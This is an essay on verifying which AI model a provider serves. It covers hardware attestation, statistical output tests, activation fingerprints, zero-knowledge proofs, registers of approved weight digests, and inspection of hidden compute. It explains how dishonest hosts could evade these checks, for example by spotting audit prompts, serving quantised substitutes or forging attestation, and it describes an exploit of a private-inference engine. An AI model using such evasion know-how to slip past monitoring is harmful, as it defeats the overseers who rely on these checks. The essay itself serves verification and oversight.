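**A careless provider** isn't trying to forge anything, so physical attacks don't matter here. Attestation is reliable evidence that the right weights were loaded, as long as the reference value is correct and the measured software covers the settings that matter. If honest mistakes are the only concern, though, a plain hash comparison takes less work.

When a dishonest provider rents its machines from a cloud company, attestation is strong evidence if the verifier also checks who runs the machines. Without that check, the provider could buy one server, extract its key and pretend to be in a guarded data centre. A regulator should therefore require an ownership certificate from the cloud company as well as the usual attestation report. The cloud company must have no stake in the model, which rules out a developer's own cloud.

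When the host controls the hardware, an attestation report from current chips is, on its own, little better than a signed declaration. The report is still useful to a domestic regulator, which can send inspectors, seal machines, question staff and punish a false report. Combined with those powers, attestation narrows down what the inspectors have to look for.

A rival state is much harder to check. Until both sides have hardware that neither can secretly open or misprogram, a valid report alone should not count as proof of compliance with a treaty, and inspectors should test it against other evidence, such as recomputed answers. A missing or invalid report is more informative, because a host that has agreed to provide valid ones then has to explain why it did not.

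## Checking the answers instead of the machine

If a host can forge attestation reports, an inspector needs evidence that doesn't come from the host's chips. The model's answers may provide some, because different models tend to answer differently. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that judging a model from its output alone is unreliable. The evidence is much stronger if the inspector has the weights or the provider supplies a cryptographic proof with the answer.

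### Tests that need only text

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues defeated it with a system prompt that told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models to call themselves Llama. Even without that prompt, the models correctly reported their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time.

A better approach compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service under test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this in 2024 as model equality testing. If the same model wrote both sets, two answers from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures any departure from this:

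MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy (P), y and y′ are answers from the service (Q), and E is the average over many pairs. The function k scores how alike two answers are, which Cai and colleagues did by counting the positions where both have the same token. To see whether a result could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the auditor reports a difference.

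Suppose a trusted model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and a substitute answers "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers from the trusted model match with probability 0.68, two from the substitute with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the provider sends only 20% of requests to the substitute, the service says "yes" 76% of the time and MMD² falls to 0.0032. MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of requests diverted, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

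Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. They mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copies, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider. For a smaller model, the test rarely detected even a complete switch to the 8-bit copy.

Their other text-only tests did no better against quantisation:

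- **Classifiers.** They trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples per model version to separate four models from their 8-bit copies. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, which is no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time.
- **Benchmarks.** Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. A provider that hides its temperature setting can also blame a lower score on the temperature.
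- **Exact comparison.** With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so two copies ought to give identical answers. Over 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models.

### A cheap test for resellers

Text tests work much better when the substitute is a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, from October 2026, uses five short prompts that each ask for a choice from a fixed list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models show characteristic preferences when asked to choose at random. The auditor sends each prompt 50 times, compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted service, and combines the five results into one probability that the difference is due to chance.

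The researchers tried this on 16 models from 10 families, substituting each model for each of the others. Nearly all of the 240 substitutions gave strong evidence of a difference, including those within a family. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. One audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the stored answers cost at most 96 cents per model. In simulations, the researchers also used the same counts to identify the substitute and estimate what share of requests it had answered.

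This doesn't contradict Cai and colleagues, because none of the 16 models is a quantised copy of another. The auditor also needs a trusted service for comparison, which a reseller's customer can usually get from the developer. If the developer is under suspicion, an inspector would have to produce the reference answers from the inspected snapshot.

The settings also have to match. With small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. But with changes to the style or format of the answers, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1%, even though its weights were the same. A failed test is therefore a reason to question the provider, but it doesn't prove fraud.

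Finally, the reseller mustn't recognise the prompts. If an auditor repeats the same five prompts 50 times each, the reseller can easily spot them and send them to the genuine model. Auditors should write new prompts regularly, which is affordable because reference answers for one prompt cost about 1 to 19 cents.

### Recomputing an answer with the weights

An inspector with the weights can run the model over a prompt and its answer to check whether the model would plausibly have written that text. If the service reports the probability of each token, the inspector can also compare those probabilities with the model's own. Cai and colleagues consider this comparison the strongest software-only test, but in March 2025 four of the 11 services they surveyed reported no probabilities.

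Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use the model's internal values, or activations, instead. The procedure has three steps:

1. While generating an answer, the provider takes the largest activations from the model's last layer and encodes them in a short fingerprint.
2. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the finished answer. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
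3. The verifier compares its activations with the fingerprint and accepts small differences.

For a model with 4,096 activations per token at 16 bits each, the raw values for 32 tokens take up about 262 KB, while the fingerprint takes up 258 bytes. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the fingerprint detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, but they list 8-bit formats, small fine-tunes and speculative decoding among its limits.

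A dishonest provider can write the answer with a cheap model, then run the approved model over the finished text once to get genuine activations. To catch this, the verifier also has to check that the approved model would have chosen each token under the agreed sampling settings. This check requires the random numbers the provider used.

### Why the numbers never quite match

Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding a second 1. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPUs usually keep more digits for running totals, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

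A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split, which can slightly change the result, can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change too. This is why a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, as Thinking Machines Lab pointed out in a post quoted in jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

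The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. One way to set it is to run the approved model on several kinds of GPU, run some likely substitutes, and choose a threshold between the two groups of results. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead uses each operation's recorded inputs to calculate how large its rounding error could be. Errors then can't build up from layer to layer, which keeps the tolerance tight. Honest runs of five models passed all of the roughly 1.85 million checks on matrix multiplications. With either method, a provider can still make changes whose effects stay within the tolerance.

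Deterministic inference would remove the need for a tolerance, and engineers have partly achieved it. Some GPU code now gives the same result however many requests the machine handles at once, though different chips may still round differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces all floating-point steps with exact integer arithmetic, so its version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same answer bit for bit wherever it runs. It generated text as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version for one user, and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 users at once.

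The integer version is less accurate than the 16-bit model. Their most likely tokens matched at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and the integer version's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.3% higher. Exact matching is possible today, but few providers will accept a worse model to get it. An inspector would also have to examine the integer version itself, as with any quantised copy.

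### Spot checks on secret weights

Ordinary users don't have a secret model's weights, so they can't recompute anything. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, let a TEE on the provider's side do it for them:

1. The provider serves the model on ordinary hardware, divides its layers into blocks and saves the values that pass from one block to the next.
2. It sends the user hashes of those values, so it can't change them later.
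3. The user picks a block at random.
4. A TEE loads only that block, checks the hashes, recomputes the block's output and compares it with the saved values within a tolerance.
5. The user receives the verdict but never sees the weights.

A provider that used a different model throughout would probably fail the check on the first block tested. If it altered only one block in 20, checking one random block in each of 59 answers would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁵⁹).

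The TEE can run on an ordinary processor and needs room for only one block, so the method suits models on AI chips without their own TEE. But Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the TEE from their threat model. A host that can extract a processor's keys could fake these verdicts as easily as an attestation report.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a TEE. The provider commits to all the model's internal values in a Merkle tree, then reveals those along a few random paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof took 12.4. A change outside the revealed paths can escape notice. Each proof also reveals the weights along its path, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

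### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs work for individual answers as well as for evaluation results. In outline, the provider:

1. publishes a commitment to the weights;
2. rewrites the model in integer arithmetic, so that every step becomes an exact equation;
3. runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values, encoded as polynomials;
4. shows that the equations hold at random points, which a hash function picks so that the provider can't choose them.

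Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false calculation almost certainly fails the check. In Solberg's system, a false proof has about a 2^−103 chance of passing per attempt. An inspector would still have to confirm that the published commitment comes from the inspected snapshot.

These proofs have become far cheaper since 2024, when one took 46 minutes for a tiny model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. At that rate, a million tokens take about 2.5 hours and cost about $6 if an H100 costs $2.50 an hour.

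That figure covers all the text the model reads. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage, and takes about nine seconds on the same GPU. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser test than whether each token was the model's first choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so a provider could favour some plausible words over others. A reply the provider cut short also passes as complete. The integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions.

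Solberg's Sable covers sampling and the end of the reply. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so for now it is only suitable for open models.

Both systems produce proofs for integer models, whereas most providers serve floating-point ones. Song's FlashProve-Next tries to close this gap with proofs about random samples of the computation the provider ran. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proofs require about 6.6 times as much work. The main demonstration so far is a 450-second proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the system is still a research prototype.

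### Comparison with attestation

| Method | With secret weights | If the provider treats tests differently | Small changes such as quantisation | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tests | Work, given a trusted service for comparison | Fail if the provider recognises the test | Mostly miss them | None |
| Activation fingerprints | Only a verifier with the weights can check them | Hold up if every answer carries one | Catch those larger than the tolerance | The verifier's own machine |
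| Recomputing blocks in a TEE | Works | Holds up if the provider commits before the user picks a block | Catches those larger than the tolerance | The processor's TEE |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Work | Hold up if the provider can't predict which answers it must prove | Catch any change to the committed integer model | None |
| Attestation | Works | Holds up if every user gets evidence by default | Catches any change to the measured files | The chips, and whoever guards them |

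Attestation also adds little overhead, so it is the best single method for everyday use when the host is trustworthy. The other methods are most useful where attestation is unavailable or the hardware may be compromised.

A reseller's customers often have no attestation. They can start with the cheap text test, which doesn't need the reseller's cooperation, and ask for the developer's signed receipts if the model fails. An honest reseller should be able to pass these on.

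A regulator that holds the inspected weights can combine receipts with recomputation. The receipts record the system prompt, temperature and other settings needed for a fair comparison. The regulator tests whether the receipts are true by recomputing the answers on its own machines. A host with a stolen signing key could forge a receipt for any answer, but a cheaper model's answers would often fail the comparison. Recomputation requires reading conversations, so the regulator should use prompts from its own undercover accounts or from users who agree to share theirs.

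Rival states may be unwilling to give each other their model weights. The host could instead publish a Merkle root of each day's answers, and the inspector could then demand zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of them. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove an answer as a fast server takes to read the same text. Proving one answer in 1,000 would therefore add less than 10% to the host's computing. As with undercover checks, about 300 proofs would probably expose a host that had used another model for 1% of the answers.

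This is the most promising way to avoid trusting a rival's chips, though the host would have to serve the integer model and accept its lower accuracy. It also covers only the answers that the host includes in the published root. A host could run a separate service for a few chosen users and leave its answers out, and none of these methods can test answers that the inspector never learns about.

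## Keeping the proof valid through updates and across all machines

Attestation and cryptographic proofs both compare what a machine ran with a value that someone approved earlier. Providers often change their weights, software and prompts, so somebody has to keep the approved values up to date. Otherwise every honest update would look like fraud, and users would learn to ignore the warnings.

### A register of approved digests

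A public register could hold the approved values. Each entry would contain a digest, what it identifies (weights, a serving image, a system prompt or firmware), the certificate behind the approval, the signatures of those who approved it and an expiry date.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses a similar process for its Model Vault Encrypted service. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the company publishes the expected measurements for each software version as signed releases. When the serving machine is an AMD machine, a program on the customer's computer downloads a release, checks its signature and compares the expected measurements with the serving machine's report. If they don't match, the program refuses the connection before sending any data. Every machine that serves the customer has to pass the same policy.

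Cohere writes the serving code, and the company's published list of measured items includes firmware, kernel, serving software and GPU drivers but doesn't mention the weights. A register meant to prove inspection should include the weights and require both the inspector and the provider to sign every entry. The inspector's signature would prevent the provider from approving its own changes. If someone stole the inspector's key, they still couldn't add a server image that leaks conversations without the provider's signature.

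Withdrawing an approval should be easier than granting one, so either party should be able to do it alone. Between rival states, that rule would let one side shut down the other's service, so a treaty might need a joint panel to confirm each withdrawal.

The longest a withdrawal can take to reach users is the sum of three periods: the maximum age of the register copy that the user's software accepts, the time an attestation result stays valid, and the time a connection can stay open. If these are 24 hours, five minutes and one hour, a withdrawn version could keep answering for just over 25 hours. Cohere's attestation tokens on Intel machines last only a few minutes, so in a system like that the age of the register copy would matter most.

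When a digest is missing from the register, the user's software should refuse to send the prompt and tell the user whether the digest is unknown, which may only mean that an approval is late, or withdrawn, which suggests danger. The software could offer an older approved model in the meantime. It shouldn't offer a "continue anyway" button, because a dishonest provider could then serve anything to users who have got used to pressing it.

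### Which changes need a new inspection

The easiest response to a change is to add the new expected measurement to the register as a reference value. Issuing a new certificate takes more work because someone has to sign a finding about the changed system. A new inspection requires testing the model again.

| Event | What stops matching | What the inspector has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or a new adapter | Weights' digest | Carry out a new inspection and issue a new certificate |
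| New quantisation of an inspected model | Weights' digest | Run a shorter inspection of the exact file and issue a new certificate |
| Same numbers in a repackaged file | Weights' digest | Compare the numbers and add a reference value |
| Serving-code patch that leaves answers unchanged | Software measurement | Review the patch and add a reference value |
| Serving-code patch that changes answers | Software measurement | Run short tests, issue a new certificate and add a reference value |
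| New system prompt | Prompt's hash | Run short tests and approve the new hash, with a new certificate if the old one doesn't cover such prompts |
| Firmware fix | Firmware measurement or version | Add a reference value, and reissue certificates if the chip maker revokes the old version |

Serving-code patches are the hardest to classify, because someone has to decide whether a patch changes the model's answers. The inspector could run a few thousand fixed prompts before and after the patch, on the same type of chip and with deterministic code. If every token probability is identical, a code review and a new reference value should be enough. The review is still needed because a patch could contain a trigger that none of the test prompts sets off.

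### When a hardware flaw cancels certificates

Chip makers sometimes find flaws in the firmware or microcode that TEEs depend on. They release a fix and revoke the old version, and verifiers then reject reports from machines that still run it. A provider can install the fix on its serving machines, restart them and produce new reports.

Audit certificates are harder to keep valid if a TEE signed them. Imamura explains that a certificate issued under a revoked version fails verification, so someone has to rerun the audit on a repaired machine. Build certificates fail in the same way, so the program has to be rebuilt. If the rebuilt program has a different measurement, the developer also has to redeploy it. A reproducible build avoids this by producing the same measurement. A certificate signed with an inspector's own key stays valid as long as the inspection didn't rely on the flawed hardware.

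Repeating an audit can change the result even if the weights are the same. Suppose the pass mark is 90% on 500 questions, and each answer independently has a 90.5% chance of being right. The model would fail about a third of its audits by chance. The register therefore needs a rule for conflicting results. For example, it could combine the new answers with the old ones unless there is reason to think someone forged the first result.

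One flaw could invalidate every certificate from a generation of processors at once. A short grace period would keep services running while inspectors repeat the audits. But if the flaw lets attackers forge reports, the grace period should cover only certificates that entered a public log well before the flaw became known. A physical attack such as TEE.fail may never trigger a revocation, because Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope.

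### Sixty combinations or twelve digests

Suppose a provider serves one snapshot in three precisions, with four serving images for different machines and five system prompts for different products. These parts combine into 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 complete systems. If the inspector approves each part separately, the register needs only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 digests.

The difference grows with every update. A patch to one serving image creates 15 new combinations but only one digest, and a new system prompt creates 12 combinations and one digest. Some hardware combines several parts into one measurement, for example when the kernel command line includes the weights' Merkle root. The user's software can then calculate the expected measurement from the approved parts, so the register still doesn't need an entry for each combination.

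Approving the parts separately assumes that they don't interact in a way that matters. For example, it assumes that a prompt that works safely with the 16-bit weights also works safely with the 4-bit weights. That is doubtful, because a 4-bit copy might follow the prompt's safety rules less reliably. Similarly, a fault in one serving image might appear at only one precision.

The inspector can test for many such problems with 20 well-chosen systems instead of all 60. Those 20 cover all 47 pairs of parts (12 of precision and image, 15 of precision and prompt, and 20 of image and prompt). To choose them, the inspector numbers the prompts 0 to 4, the images 0 to 3 and the precisions 0 to 2, then tests every prompt *i* with every image *j*, using the precision whose number is the remainder of (*i* + *j*) divided by 3.

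These 20 tests leave 40 systems untested, so they could still miss a fault that occurs only with one particular combination of precision, image and prompt. If a pair fails, the register can list it as forbidden, and the user's software can reject it even though both digests are approved. These tests seem a reasonable compromise for most services, but a full inspection is worthwhile for the few combinations that handle most of the traffic.

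### Security patches that cannot wait

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an attack on NEAR AI, a provider of private AI services. The attack exploited a flaw in SGLang, the inference engine NEAR AI was running inside its TEEs. SGLang's command for updating weights can execute code contained in incoming data, and NEAR AI had never set the administrator password meant to protect it. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, to reach one of the engine's administrative commands and run malicious code.

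A company called teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August it reported that the engine's control commands required no password, but it missed the two flaws that made the attack possible. A register based on its reviews could therefore have listed the vulnerable image as approved. Once an attack like this begins, the old image has to come off the register immediately. If approving the replacement takes a week, the provider must choose between shutting down and running software that attackers are already exploiting.

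The emergency rule for filters would be too loose for serving-code patches, which can change anything. The provider could enter the patched image as provisional, with a second signature from an outside on-call engineer. The engineer would sign only after reading the change and confirming that the image was built from the changed source code. The entry would expire after seven days unless the inspector approved it. Users' software would display the provisional status, and customers with strict requirements could refuse the service.

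Publishing the patch immediately could show attackers where the vulnerability is, so the engineer might read it in confidence and the provider might publish it only after all its machines are patched. A provider could abuse the rule by declaring emergencies too often. To guard against this, the register should show how many provisional entries each provider has used, and the inspector should later recompute some answers from each provisional period.

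### Why one valid report doesn't cover the other machines

Even a perfectly maintained register applies only to machines that someone checks. In November, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Phala, another provider, sells only TEE-based services, but Miller reports that its breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. A valid report from another Phala machine would not have revealed the problem.

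If users' software refused any service without a valid report, an unattested machine would get no traffic from those users. This would protect people who want the inspected model, but customers who want an uninspected one would use software that doesn't require a report. Such a customer might be a government agency that has arranged with the provider to use a version without safeguards.

To find such a service, inspectors would need an account of all the provider's computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart describe the monitoring of every copy of a deployed model as difficult, because it requires that all inference be known. They suggest security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, combined with close monitoring of that site. For large training runs they describe "compute accounting", which could work for serving too:

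1. Inspectors count the AI chips and check that none leave the site unrecorded.
2. The operator keeps a record of what each chip did.
3. Inspectors verify the record, for example by re-running samples of the work on machines that both sides trust.
4. The operator shows that too little chip time remains unexplained for a violation.

The last step is much harder for serving than for training. If inspectors verified 99.9% of the chip time in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the remaining 0.1% would equal 100 chips working full time, enough for 12 machines with eight GPUs each. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, but this is meant to block training while allowing text inference, so it wouldn't stop a hidden service.

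The first remedy does not work for models that a company uses only internally, because the staff who use them run the company's own software, and no outsider's program can refuse the connection. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, Anthropic chose early in the year not to release its Mythos model to the public because it could help cyberattackers. A public register would have revealed little about how such a model was used inside the company.

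People on site can find out more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Embedded assessors could also ask for the digest of every model in internal use and compare the list with what the machines have loaded. They would still need the capacity account to know whether the list was complete.

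### Who offers attested models in late 2026

Companies already sell attested AI services, but mainly to protect customers' privacy.

| Provider or project | Models | Stage | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala, Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, Fortanix, Chutes | Mostly open-weight | On sale | Users' privacy |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Models in Cohere's service for businesses | On sale | Customers' privacy |
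| Apple, Google and Meta | Models behind their own apps and devices | In use | Users' privacy |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | OpenAI's frontier models | Test with a small group | Customers' privacy |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Secret models on customers' machines | Developer preview | Protection of weights |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model | Research system | Proof of which model answered |

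Phala's *Private Inference* lists models such as GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 27B from several of these providers. Open-weight models are well suited to identity checks because anyone can download the weights and compute their hash. The market is still small. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI providers, each day.

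The larger developers are moving in the same direction. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere planned to open its full serving software so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that on 25 November OpenAI began testing a system meant to prevent even OpenAI from reading what customers send or receive. A service can do this without identifying the weights, because a different model in the same protected machine would keep conversations just as private.

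No frontier developer appears to publish a hash of a closed model's weights that users can check. Phala's *OpenAI* page for GPT-5.5 offers a receipt and an attestation report for the gateway, but no such hash. A report on the gateway alone doesn't prove which weights produced the answer.

Developers do have a commercial reason to go further. The AViD summary says that proof of which version is running would also help a company detect tampering by insiders, and it calls the problem tractable with current methods. But it considers confidential computing generally unsuitable so far for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. This is consistent with the difficulty of running one protected model across several machines.

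### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a standard for developers whose customers want to run a secret model on their own machines. Its format resembles the register described above, but its purpose is different. "WCM protects the model from the customer," OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

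Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation) describes a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign the manifest. As in the key-release method described earlier, only a machine with an approved measurement gets the decryption key. The machine must then renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and erase the key.

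Regular renewal would also help in an inspection scheme, because a withdrawn version would stop working without renewal, even if some users' software still had an old register. The inspector could join the builder and custodian as a third signer. This would control what customers run but not what the developer runs, since the developer has its own unencrypted copy of the weights and doesn't need the key.

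The public demonstration tests only the decision rule. It releases a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refuses it for a changed one, but it runs in one ordinary Python process with synthetic attestation evidence. Its 91 checks all pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. Those runs are better evidence that the method works on real hardware, though outsiders can't repeat them with the public demonstration alone.

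### Does any law require weight digests?

No law appears to require a frontier developer to publish hashes of its weights or to attest its serving machines. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. None of these layers, as reported, includes weight hashes.

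According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. The White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* concerns how models behave, such as whether they gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways, and doesn't mention checking that the deployed model is the one that was audited.

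The auditors could still ask for digests. Hashing even a very large model takes minutes, and the January standards could require each company to record the digest of every model it tests and every model it deploys. An auditor could then at least catch honest mistakes, without waiting years for hardware that rival states both trust.
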